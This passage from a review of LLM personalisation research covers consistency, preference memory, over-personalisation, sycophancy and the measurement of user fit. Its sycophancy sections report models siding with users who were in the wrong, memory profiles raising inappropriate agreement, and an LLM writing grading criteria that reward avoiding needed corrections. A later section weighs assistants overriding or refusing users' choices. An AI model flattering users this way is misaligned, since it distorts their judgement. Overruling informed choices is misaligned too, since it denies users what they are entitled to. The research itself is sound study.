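| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | under €0.10 | €0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €0.92 | €1.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.51 | €2.59 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €3.23 | €10.88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €0.55 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €10.50 | €29.99 |

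Writing in the first person halved GPT-4o's price for an hour of someone's time and more than doubled DeepSeek's, though an hour's worth doesn't depend on who describes the offer. Prices in different languages did not clearly follow the cost of living, even though language could be a clue to what people earn. Other changes are easier to defend. For example, Mixtral's price rose to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor, which may be sensible because a patient could be in pain.

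In one case, adding or removing a single space changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer from accept to reject. The researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, to zero, so ordinary randomness is an unlikely explanation. They found this case by accident while fixing their code, so it doesn't show how often a space matters. Some models also tended to turn down rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, and each model refused money that came with no inconvenience in at least one scenario. Having the models reason first reduced many of these oddities, though it also changed their prices.

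Tailoring did not cause these inconsistencies. The prompts did not state how much the user valued their time, so the models relied on defaults that depended on the wording. Knowing a user's preference could therefore make decisions more consistent. If a user values an hour at €15, a formula can accept any offer above €15 and reject the rest, however the user words the request. Cedro and colleagues did not test this, and the models they used are old by late-2026 standards. But in the flight study by Qiu and colleagues, a formula made better use of LLMs' estimates of a user's preferences than the LLMs themselves did.

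Another approach is to train the model to give equivalent answers to equivalent prompts. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried this with questions about jobs and investments. They trained a model on pairs of equivalent questions with this reward:

R = α · H + β · F

H measures how much information an answer contains, and F is higher when the answers to the two versions contain similar amounts of information. The weights α and β add up to one. Without H, the model could get a high reward by giving everyone equally uninformative answers.

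The researchers measure information by entropy, calculated from how often each symbol appears in the text. This is a poor measure of whether two answers agree. "Plan A beats plan B" and "Plan B beats plan A" contain the same symbols, so they have the same entropy, and the reward would score these opposite recommendations as perfectly consistent.

The results are also weak. In the job questions, the average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. The original difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the one for investment questions. Of 51 individual questions, three showed a significant difference before training and two did afterwards, about as many as chance would produce. Rewarding agreement between versions is a sound idea, but a useful reward would have to compare what the answers recommend.

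### Equal treatment when circumstances match

Prabhune and colleagues present their method as a way to make models consistent across different wordings, but they tested only prompts that varied the user's gender. One pair consisted of a question about which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI, followed by either "I am a boy" or "I am a girl". Their experiment therefore tests equal treatment more directly than consistency across paraphrases.

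Cedro and colleagues also varied gender. Gemini's price for an hour's wait was €0.30 for a woman and €0.76 for a man, and Mixtral's prices were €5.41 and €8.29. For most of the other models, mentioning a gender changed the price more than switching between genders did. GPT-4o's price, for instance, rose from €5.32 with no gender given to €6.39 for a woman and €6.15 for a man. None of these users had said anything about how they valued their time, so there was no good reason for the prices to differ.

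Prabhune and colleagues argue that an answer should vary only with circumstances that are explicit and legitimately relevant. Pregnancy, for example, is relevant to medical advice, and to insurance because it affects how much care someone will need. The relevance of a person's social group is harder to judge, because knowing the group may help an assistant predict the person's needs before they have told it anything.

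Suppose an assistant serves two equally large groups. In the first, half the people will need $4,000 of care and half will need $300. In the second, 20% will need $4,000 and 80% will need $300. The assistant recommends whichever of the two earlier plans has the lower average cost.

| What the assistant knows | Recommendation | Average cost per person | Same plan for people with the same needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
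| Only the overall averages | Plan B for everyone | $2,290 | Yes |
| The user's group | Plan B for the first group, plan A for the second | $2,180 | No |
| How much care the user will need | Plan A for $300, plan B for $4,000 | $1,822 | Yes |

If the assistant can't find out anything else, there is a real trade-off, because equal treatment costs $110 a year on average. But if users can predict their care, asking them about it saves far more than guessing from their group, and it also treats people with the same needs equally. Much of the apparent conflict between good predictions and equal treatment therefore comes from having too little feedback. Users still can't predict some risks, such as a sudden illness, and a better model can't settle whether it's fair for an assistant to estimate those risks from someone's group.

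### The same preference applied over time

A preference that a user mentions once should still affect later decisions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this called PrefEval. In one example, a user says they dislike jazz and, after some unrelated conversation, asks what to do in New Orleans. The model passes if its recommendations respect the preference. For most models, the pass rate fell below 10% after ten unrelated exchanges.

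The figures below are for restaurant recommendations. The reminder is a single sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | 10 exchanges | 10 exchanges, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300 exchanges, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

In these tests, models often ignored preferences they could have found. The reminder added no new information about the user, yet it raised Gemini's score from 7% to 91% in the shorter conversations. The researchers chose requests for which a generic answer would probably violate the preference, so these figures don't measure how often users would notice a problem in ordinary conversations.

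Claude 3 Sonnet also followed a user's first preference more often when the conversation contained others on unrelated subjects. In another test, the model was more likely to follow the current preference if an earlier one contradicted it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that several preferences together draw the model's attention to all of them. Fine-tuning a small Mistral model on conversations with ten unrelated exchanges between the preference and the request also helped it follow preferences in conversations with 70 such exchanges.

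The models in PrefEval are out of date, but newer ones have similar problems. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and five other models with 100 simulated users. Scores fell as conversations became longer and as users expressed their preferences less directly, for instance by describing a bad experience instead of naming a dislike. Moving unrelated conversations to the end of a history of about 142,000 tokens lowered scores further, so the distance between the preference and the request mattered as well as the total length. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did best overall but also declined most clearly, partly because the other models were already doing little to follow preferences.

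Reminders helped here too. In the longest histories, of about 247,000 tokens, searching for the five most relevant past exchanges and putting them in the prompt worked better. Forgetting therefore looks like an error that developers can reduce without giving up anything important.

Extending a preference to a new subject is harder. A user who buys cruelty-free, environmentally friendly cosmetics may want similar cleaning products, but the models tested by Guo and colleagues did worse on such inferences than on the original preferences. Finding old messages more reliably won't necessarily help, because the user never stated the new preference.

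Models also don't always use the preferences they remember. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), 16 systems often answered questions about a simulated user's preferences accurately but failed to act on those preferences, especially in matters of health and emotion. BayesBench found a similar gap between identifying a type of film viewer and predicting that viewer's ratings.

### Preferences applied where they don't belong

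A model can also follow a preference too consistently. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that applies the preference will recommend music that keeps them awake.

When a stored preference was irrelevant to a request, people recognised this 86% of the time. The four LLMs tested did so 6% to 38% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12%. The researchers conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, although the smallest model scored lowest. *OP-Bench* (2026) offers a partial explanation, as it found that models paid much more attention to stored memories than to the user's request, even after adjusting for length.

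*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) tested for a similar problem in formal messages. One simulated user liked the nickname Rambo, and a model opened a message to the user's insurance agent with "It's Rambo here!" All ten models could recall every preference, so they failed at deciding when to use them. Models that applied more of the appropriate preferences also tended to apply more of the inappropriate ones, which suggests a trade-off.

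A better prompt removed much of it. The researchers told four models to use preferences that suited the task and leave out the others.

| Model | Inappropriate preferences applied, before → after | Appropriate preferences applied, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% → 13% | 89% → 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% → 41% | 88% → 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% → 14% | 88% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% → 22% | 87% → 87% |

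Gemini's rate of misuse fell by 74 percentage points, and its rate of proper use fell by four. But the researchers had left out borderline cases, and relevance is harder to judge in many real decisions. Feng and colleagues tested an instruction to consider whether each preference applied, and it did not help. On a set of failures from a commercial assistant, the instruction reduced the share of preferences handled correctly from 55% to 24%.

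Their own method, RP-Reasoner, uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the request:

P(intention | request, memories) ∝ P(request | intention, memories) · P(intention | memories)

The system lists several things the user might want, predicts how the user would have asked for each, and compares these predictions with the actual request. Someone who wanted a strong rhythm would probably have asked for energetic music, so a request for help with sleeping suggests that a preference for strong rhythm doesn't apply. The system also takes into account how likely each intention is, given the information it has about the user. In cases where the commercial assistant had failed, this method raised the share of preferences handled correctly to 83%. But in the researchers' own test with several preferences at once, it got every preference right in only 24% of cases, up from 1%.

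Misuse can also come from reading a general statement too broadly, as when following users' privacy statements made Mistral allow more unjustified app permissions.

### What people prefer when a model uses their memories

Most of this research uses invented users, but in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to requests from their own ChatGPT histories. For each request, the same model wrote one answer with access to the person's memories and one without. The researchers also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use the memories.

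| Instruction about memories | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

More tailoring made the answers less popular, though the effect also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories by 60% to 31%. The researchers selected requests where memories made a substantial difference, so these figures don't describe every conversation.

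The judgements were not very stable. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they made the same judgement 68% of the time, so some of the disagreement between users and models may come from users' own inconsistency. Still, a model trained on these judgements predicted clear preferences 73% of the time, compared with 60% for an untrained LLM judge. Whether a memory improves an answer is therefore partly predictable, and developers can train for it.

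### The trade-offs that remain

An assistant can never be certain which memories are relevant, so it risks using one it shouldn't or missing one it needs. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both risks in 18 models. The median model let an irrelevant memory from another part of the user's life affect its answer in 53% of cases designed to provoke this. That figure overstates the everyday risk, because the researchers searched for difficult cases and counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong. The median model also failed to make full use of relevant memories in 16.5% of cases designed to require them.

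Filtering memories before the model receives them made it use irrelevant memories less often but fail to use relevant ones more often. A strict filter that kept only memories worded similarly to the request cut irrelevant use from 50% to zero, but raised failures to use relevant memories from 20% to 97%. When another LLM selected the memories instead, irrelevant use fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use relevant memories rose from 19% to 27%.

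Better judgement can reduce both kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.5 used irrelevant memories in 18% of cases and failed to use relevant ones in 2%, while Llama 4 Maverick made each mistake in 59% of cases. GPT-5.2 used irrelevant memories least often, in 4% of cases, but missed relevant ones in 23%. No model was best at both, so a developer has to decide which mistake is worse. Mentioning a user's hobby in an insurance recommendation is a minor annoyance, but overlooking their chronic illness could cost them $1,780 a year, as in the earlier example.

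Grouping the memories in the prompt by area of life, such as work or health, may also help. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used these groups instead of one long list. The best version reduced irrelevant use of memories by 8.8% on average across seven models without making the memories less useful. However, the groups can only be a guide, because relevant information often comes from another area. For example, the most important memory for a financial question about insurance may be about health.

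As with flights, the assistant has to balance the risk of reacting too slowly to a real change in preferences against the risk of reacting too quickly to an exception. If the user who hates surprise bills chooses plan A one year, they may have saved enough to cover the $3,000 deductible, or they may have overlooked the deductible. The assistant would have to ask why they switched.

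## What if a stated preference works against the user's needs?

An assistant can apply a user's stated preferences perfectly and still serve the user badly, because what people say they want may not be what they need.

Sometimes people lack information. In the earlier insurance example, someone who will need $4,000 of care may ask for the plan with the lowest premium without noticing its $3,000 deductible, and pay $1,780 more that year than they had to.

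People's preferences also change, sometimes on purpose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions people who practise an art form to appreciate it better. If someone tells an assistant they dislike opera and later takes singing lessons to learn to enjoy it, an assistant that keeps filtering out opera is working against them.

Other requests conflict with the person's own aims. After an argument, someone who wants to keep a friendship may ask for help writing a message that would end it. They know all the relevant facts, but they are angry.

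Some people form a view only when asked. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) asked people whether a computer-controlled character picking apples was behaving respectfully toward its neighbours. Few people already have an opinion about this, and several participants changed their definition of respect as they saw more examples.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people generally construct their preferences through interaction. If so, a high rate of satisfied preferences could mean either that the assistant is respecting what its users want or that it is changing what they want.

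### Agreement that pleases the user

Sycophancy is agreement that pleases the user but makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

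The news site The Decoder described a case in which someone left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Agreement is often the right response. A user who says a $3,000 deductible is too risky for them may be right, for example. Counting every agreement would therefore exaggerate how often a model agrees when it shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only agreement with claims that call for correction, qualification or resistance.

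### Does knowing the user make it worse?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an LLM. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum that had judged the posters to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

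The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile that an LLM compiled from those conversations. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | With the user's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
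| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three models, a short profile raised sycophancy much more than the conversations it was based on. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for part of the increase. Unrelated conversations without any personal details also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so some of the effect did not depend on information about the user.

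Jain and colleagues also had the students rate two models' explanations of political topics. Access to a student's conversations did not by itself bring the explanations significantly closer to the student's views. But when a model could infer those views very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement and gave them to 14 models. The long conversations in the table are about 32,000 tokens.

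| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 points |
| A long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
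| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |

A profile had the most effect when it matched the user and came directly before the message, which is where an assistant might well put it. It raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points whether the stakes were medium or high. Even without a profile, the models were less likely to give a second opinion to the users who most needed one. They agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

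Other experiments support this. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested profiles and retrieved memories, separately and together, in 13 models and report that sycophancy worsened by an average of 61.7%. This is a relative change on their own scale, so it can't be compared with the percentage points above. They also found that personalised answers more often left out options that would have been useful to the user. However, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that the effect of random user descriptions on nine models' independence of judgement depended on the role the model was playing, though the descriptions did make the models more emotionally supportive.

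Sycophancy doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of personalisation, because the size of the effect varies so much between models. In the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a matching profile added 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

A common explanation for sycophancy is that annotators prefer agreeable answers, and RLHF then trains models to give them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for this in three datasets of human comparisons. In the dataset with the strongest pattern, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time, often because the user was right, and the less agreeable answer 24.9% of the time.

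Instructions to an AI judge can also lead it to reward agreement. When the researchers had an LLM write grading criteria for "social harmony", the LLM instructed the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on criteria like these for 20 values, which they chose because the values seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that favoured the opposite values.

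### What sycophancy does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made sycophantic or not. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

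| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effect also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This is probably because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

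Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use the model again. An assistant that learns from its users' ratings could therefore become more sycophantic as it fits those ratings better.

The experiments had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who was right, so becoming more confident was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation and did not vary how much the model knew about the user. Their results show how sycophancy can affect people, while the experiments on profiles and memory show when models become more sycophantic. A combined experiment would have to test whether users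 make worse decisions when the model has their memory profile.

### Helping people work out what they value

If people haven't yet worked out what they want, an assistant can help them do so before it learns from their answers. Blair and colleagues built a system for this called interactive-reflective dialogue alignment. It produces a personal reward model in five steps:

1. The user names a value, such as respect, and watches a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. They explain whether the agent acted respectfully in each one.
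2. An LLM suggests which features the user is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also proposes others, such as whether the agent steals apples.
3. The user says whether these features matter, and can go back and revise their explanations.
4. The system finds the example it is least sure about and asks the user to explain that one too.
5. An LLM with the whole conversation in its prompt then judges new examples on the user's behalf.

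In the fourth step, the system measures its uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 give an uncertainty of 0.2, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9, so the system would ask about the second case.

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 30 people from their university. In one study, 21 judged whether an agent collecting apples and rubbish was respectful. In the other, nine decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. After a dialogue averaging 16 to 18 minutes, each person labelled 50 new cases. The researchers used some of these to test the reward models, which would get about half right by guessing.

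| | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Personal reward model, with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Personal reward model, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone, 30 labels per person | 48% | 77% |

People differed widely in how they judged respect. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) lists 12 features that participants used. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Some excused an agent for entering a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had trespassed first. Only one pair of participants used the same set of features, which helps explain why a single network trained on everyone's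 labels did no better than guessing.

Participants agreed more about the car. Eight of the nine considered both the number of deaths and whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules. The ordinary networks did better than the dialogue here, but they needed 30 labels per person, compared with the dialogue's six examples. Reflection therefore seems most useful when people disagree and have little time to give feedback.

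The reflection may not have made anyone's values clearer. The reward model with reflection also had more information from each person, which could explain its advantage. Only one of the nine people in the car study went back to revise their explanations.

In the respect study, some participants reported that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. They labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so if the system had persuaded someone to care about rubbish, its reward model would be scored as correct for predicting that preference. The GATE researchers checked for shifted preferences, but only across whole groups. A stronger test would have people label some cases before the dialogue and again a few weeks after it.

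### Three answers to what the model should follow

Suppose the student from the first section asks for the $100 flight, which lands at 4 a.m. on the day of an exam. There are three main views on what the assistant should do.

One answer is that the assistant should follow the stated wish and book the flight. The student knows things the assistant doesn't, such as how well they sleep on planes and how much the exam matters, and they bear the consequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this approach for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people usually know how to weigh cost against comfort. It works less well for an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life over several years, because the person's preferences will change and sometimes conflict.

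Another view is that the assistant should follow the student's informed preference, meaning what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. If the student overlooked the arrival time, they would presumably want a different flight once they noticed it. This view handles missing information and careless choices well.

But informed preferences don't always settle what to do. When someone's values change, neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed. People can adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. Someone who has never been able to rest may sincerely say that they don't need it, and more facts might not change their mind. An assistant that simply optimises for current preferences may also end up manipulating those preferences.

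Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. They suggest that a good assistant:

- doesn't assume it knows the person's preferences, or that preferences from one situation apply in another;
- recognises that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best;
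- respects the values behind a request, which can matter more than the request itself, and lets those values change without manipulating them;
- respects other people, which can mean dissuading an angry user or refusing to harm someone.

The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but the standards determine how it uses that knowledge. It would tell the student about the arrival time and let them decide. It might try to talk the angry user out of sending the message to their friend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that RLHF already works partly like this, since annotators often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they like it.

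The weakness of this view is that "a good assistant" is vague, and people disagree about what one would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards for assistants. Currently, developers mostly write their own, as Anthropic did in its constitution for Claude.

### The objection from paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Both alternatives to following the stated wish are open to this objection.

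An assistant that acts on informed preferences can override what a person says by appealing to what they would have said if better informed. The person can't easily dispute this, because the assistant could treat any objection as further evidence that they are uninformed. The assistant may also be wrong. If it books the later flight because "you would have wanted it" and that flight is delayed, the student could miss the exam.

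The assistant can usually give the person the missing facts and ask what they prefer, instead of predicting the answer. The informed preference is then one the person has expressed. But the assistant can still influence that preference, because it chooses which facts to present. In the permission study, users often came to prefer the model's choice to their own, but only after reading an argument for the model's choice.

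Critics object that role standards let a company or a majority decide how much risk a person may take. Defenders can reply that respect for autonomy is itself one of the standards, so a good assistant would rarely override a choice that affects only the user. They can also argue that following stated wishes isn't neutral, because an assistant influences people through which options it lists and in what order. Cheng and colleagues' results support this, since an assistant's approval of what people had done was enough to change what they intended to do next.

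These replies justify informing people and sometimes arguing with them, but they give much weaker support for overruling an adult who understands the risk and still wants the 4 a.m. flight. Refusal is easier to justify when the choice would harm somebody else, because the objection that refusing is paternalistic no longer applies.

### Warn, ask, refuse or hand back

An assistant has four main ways to respond when a request seems to work against the user's needs.

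| Response | With the student's flight | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn and comply | Mention the 4 a.m. arrival and book the flight | The harm is small or the user can undo it | The user may read the warning too late |
| Ask again | Ask whether the student still wants the flight, given the exam | The request may be a mistake and is hard to reverse | Repeated questions are annoying and can become pressure |
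| Set fixed limits | Refuse to book any flight that lands less than eight hours before an exam | The harm is serious, or affects other people | The rule ignores good reasons for an exception |
| Hand the decision back | List the flights with their prices and arrival times and let the student choose | The choice depends on values that only the user can weigh | The user loses the benefit of delegating |

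Whether to ask again depends on the stakes, as with any question. A nonrefundable ticket justifies one more question, but a warning would be enough if the student could cancel for free.

A warning should state the specific problem. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, neither telling people that a reply came from an AI nor giving it a more machine-like tone reduced its effect on their judgement. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes will therefore probably do little, but the student can act on a warning such as "this flight lands five hours before your exam".

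Fixed limits are more acceptable when users set their own. In September, the student could tell the assistant never to book a night flight before an exam. The assistant could then refuse to book one in December, when the cheap ticket is tempting. But the student may have changed their mind for a good reason, so the assistant should let them lift the limit, perhaps after a day's delay.

None of these responses helps if sycophancy stops the assistant from noticing the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the user's profile when a task may call for correction. Jain and colleagues suggest comparing the assistant's answer with one produced without any context. If the assistant approves of a decision only when it has the user's profile, and nothing in the profile is relevant to that decision, it should also give the user the answer it produced without context.

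## How is the fit between a model's decisions and a person measured?

Researchers can compare a model's decision with what the person chose, with what the person thinks after reading the model's reasons, or with an outside standard of correctness. They can also estimate how badly a wrong choice affects the person. These measures can give very different results. On the sensitive requests in the permission study, for example, GPT-4o often disagreed with users but usually gave the answer the researchers considered correct.

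| Yardstick | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices | Agreement with choices that the researchers kept from the model | Some choices are careless, and some mistakes matter more than others |
| Verdict after reading the reasons | Whether the person accepts the decision on reflection | A persuasive argument can win acceptance for a bad decision |
| Outside standard | Whether the decision meets criteria set by experts or researchers | People can have good reasons to want something else |
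| Utility lost | How much worse the decision is for the person than their best option | Someone has to estimate the utilities, and the estimates may be wrong |

Suppose a thrifty traveller values the $100, one-stop and nonstop flights at 10, 6 and 0. Two assistants each pick the $100 flight 80% of the time, so both have an agreement of 80%. The traveller loses an average of 0.8 with the first assistant, which otherwise picks the one-stop flight, and 2 with the second, which otherwise picks the nonstop flight.

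One way to estimate utility is to ask what people would pay. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots, rate and rank them, and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The chatbot people rated highest was also the one they would pay most for 72% of the time. These stated judgements matched people's behaviour, such as which chatbot they wrote to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The payments were hypothetical, so they may not show what people would really spend.

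### Why raw agreement misleads

Held-out choices are a convenient yardstick because a developer may already have them. But the share of choices a model predicts correctly means little without two other numbers. Suppose always predicting the majority's choice is right 75% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and people repeat their own choices 90% of the time. The model has closed one third of the available gap:

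(model − majority) / (self-agreement − majority) = (80 − 75) / (90 − 75) = 1/3

Many researchers instead divide the model's accuracy by the person's self-agreement, which gives 80/90, or 89%. This makes the model sound close to perfect, although always predicting the majority's choice would score 83% by the same calculation.

The right baseline also depends on the person. If someone refuses 90% of app permission requests, a model that refuses every request will match their decisions 90% of the time without distinguishing between requests.

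A model's accuracy can exceed a person's self-agreement. If people give their usual answer 95% of the time, they will give the same answer twice only about 90% of the time, because either answer could be the exception. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 95% of the time. Against a limit of 95%, the model in the example has closed only a quarter of the gap. Self-agreement can also be too high because people remember their earlier answers, or too low because their circumstances have changed.

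### Interviews with a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study that scores a model against self-agreement. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. An LLM then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the survey twice, two weeks apart.

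The first version of the study became known for its 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is accuracy divided by self-agreement, not the share of answers the model got right. A model given only demographic facts scored about 70% on the same measure.

In 2026, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 and added more baselines. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracy figures.

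| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Divided by self-agreement | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

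Demographic facts were hardly better than the most common answer, although they look useful in the third column. The interview closed half the gap.

The researchers also checked whether the predictions were specific to the person or just what the LLM would predict for anyone. When the LLM was given demographic facts, its predictions matched those of a model with no information about the person 75% of the time, and the person's real answers only 61% of the time. When it was given interviews and survey answers, its predictions matched the no-information model's 64% of the time and the person's real answers 73% of the time. A developer could run the same check on a personalised assistant with little extra work.

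The results were worse for decisions. Participants also played five economic games for real money, such as choosing how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, always predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and predicting from the interview and survey answers gave 0.29. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The two-hour interviews about people's lives therefore helped to predict their opinions but not their choices in the games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may not reveal how people apply their values when they have something to gain, and that records of behaviour could help.

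### Two thousand digital twins

Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, but *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset that anyone can use for similar tests. In four sessions, 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and choices. The last session repeated 88 questions to measure how often people gave the same answer twice. The researchers gave an LLM each person's answers to the other questions and had this "digital twin" predict the person's answers to the 88.

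Their accuracy measure gives partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin predicts 6, the twin scores 0.83. Near misses get so much credit that random guessing scored 59%. The twins scored 72% and the participants themselves 82%. The reported ratio of the twins' score to the participants' is 88%, but random guessing would have a ratio of 72%. The twins' score was 56% of the way from random guessing to the participants' score.

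Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used stricter baselines in a follow-up, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

| What the LLM had | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No LLM, random guesses | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
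| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

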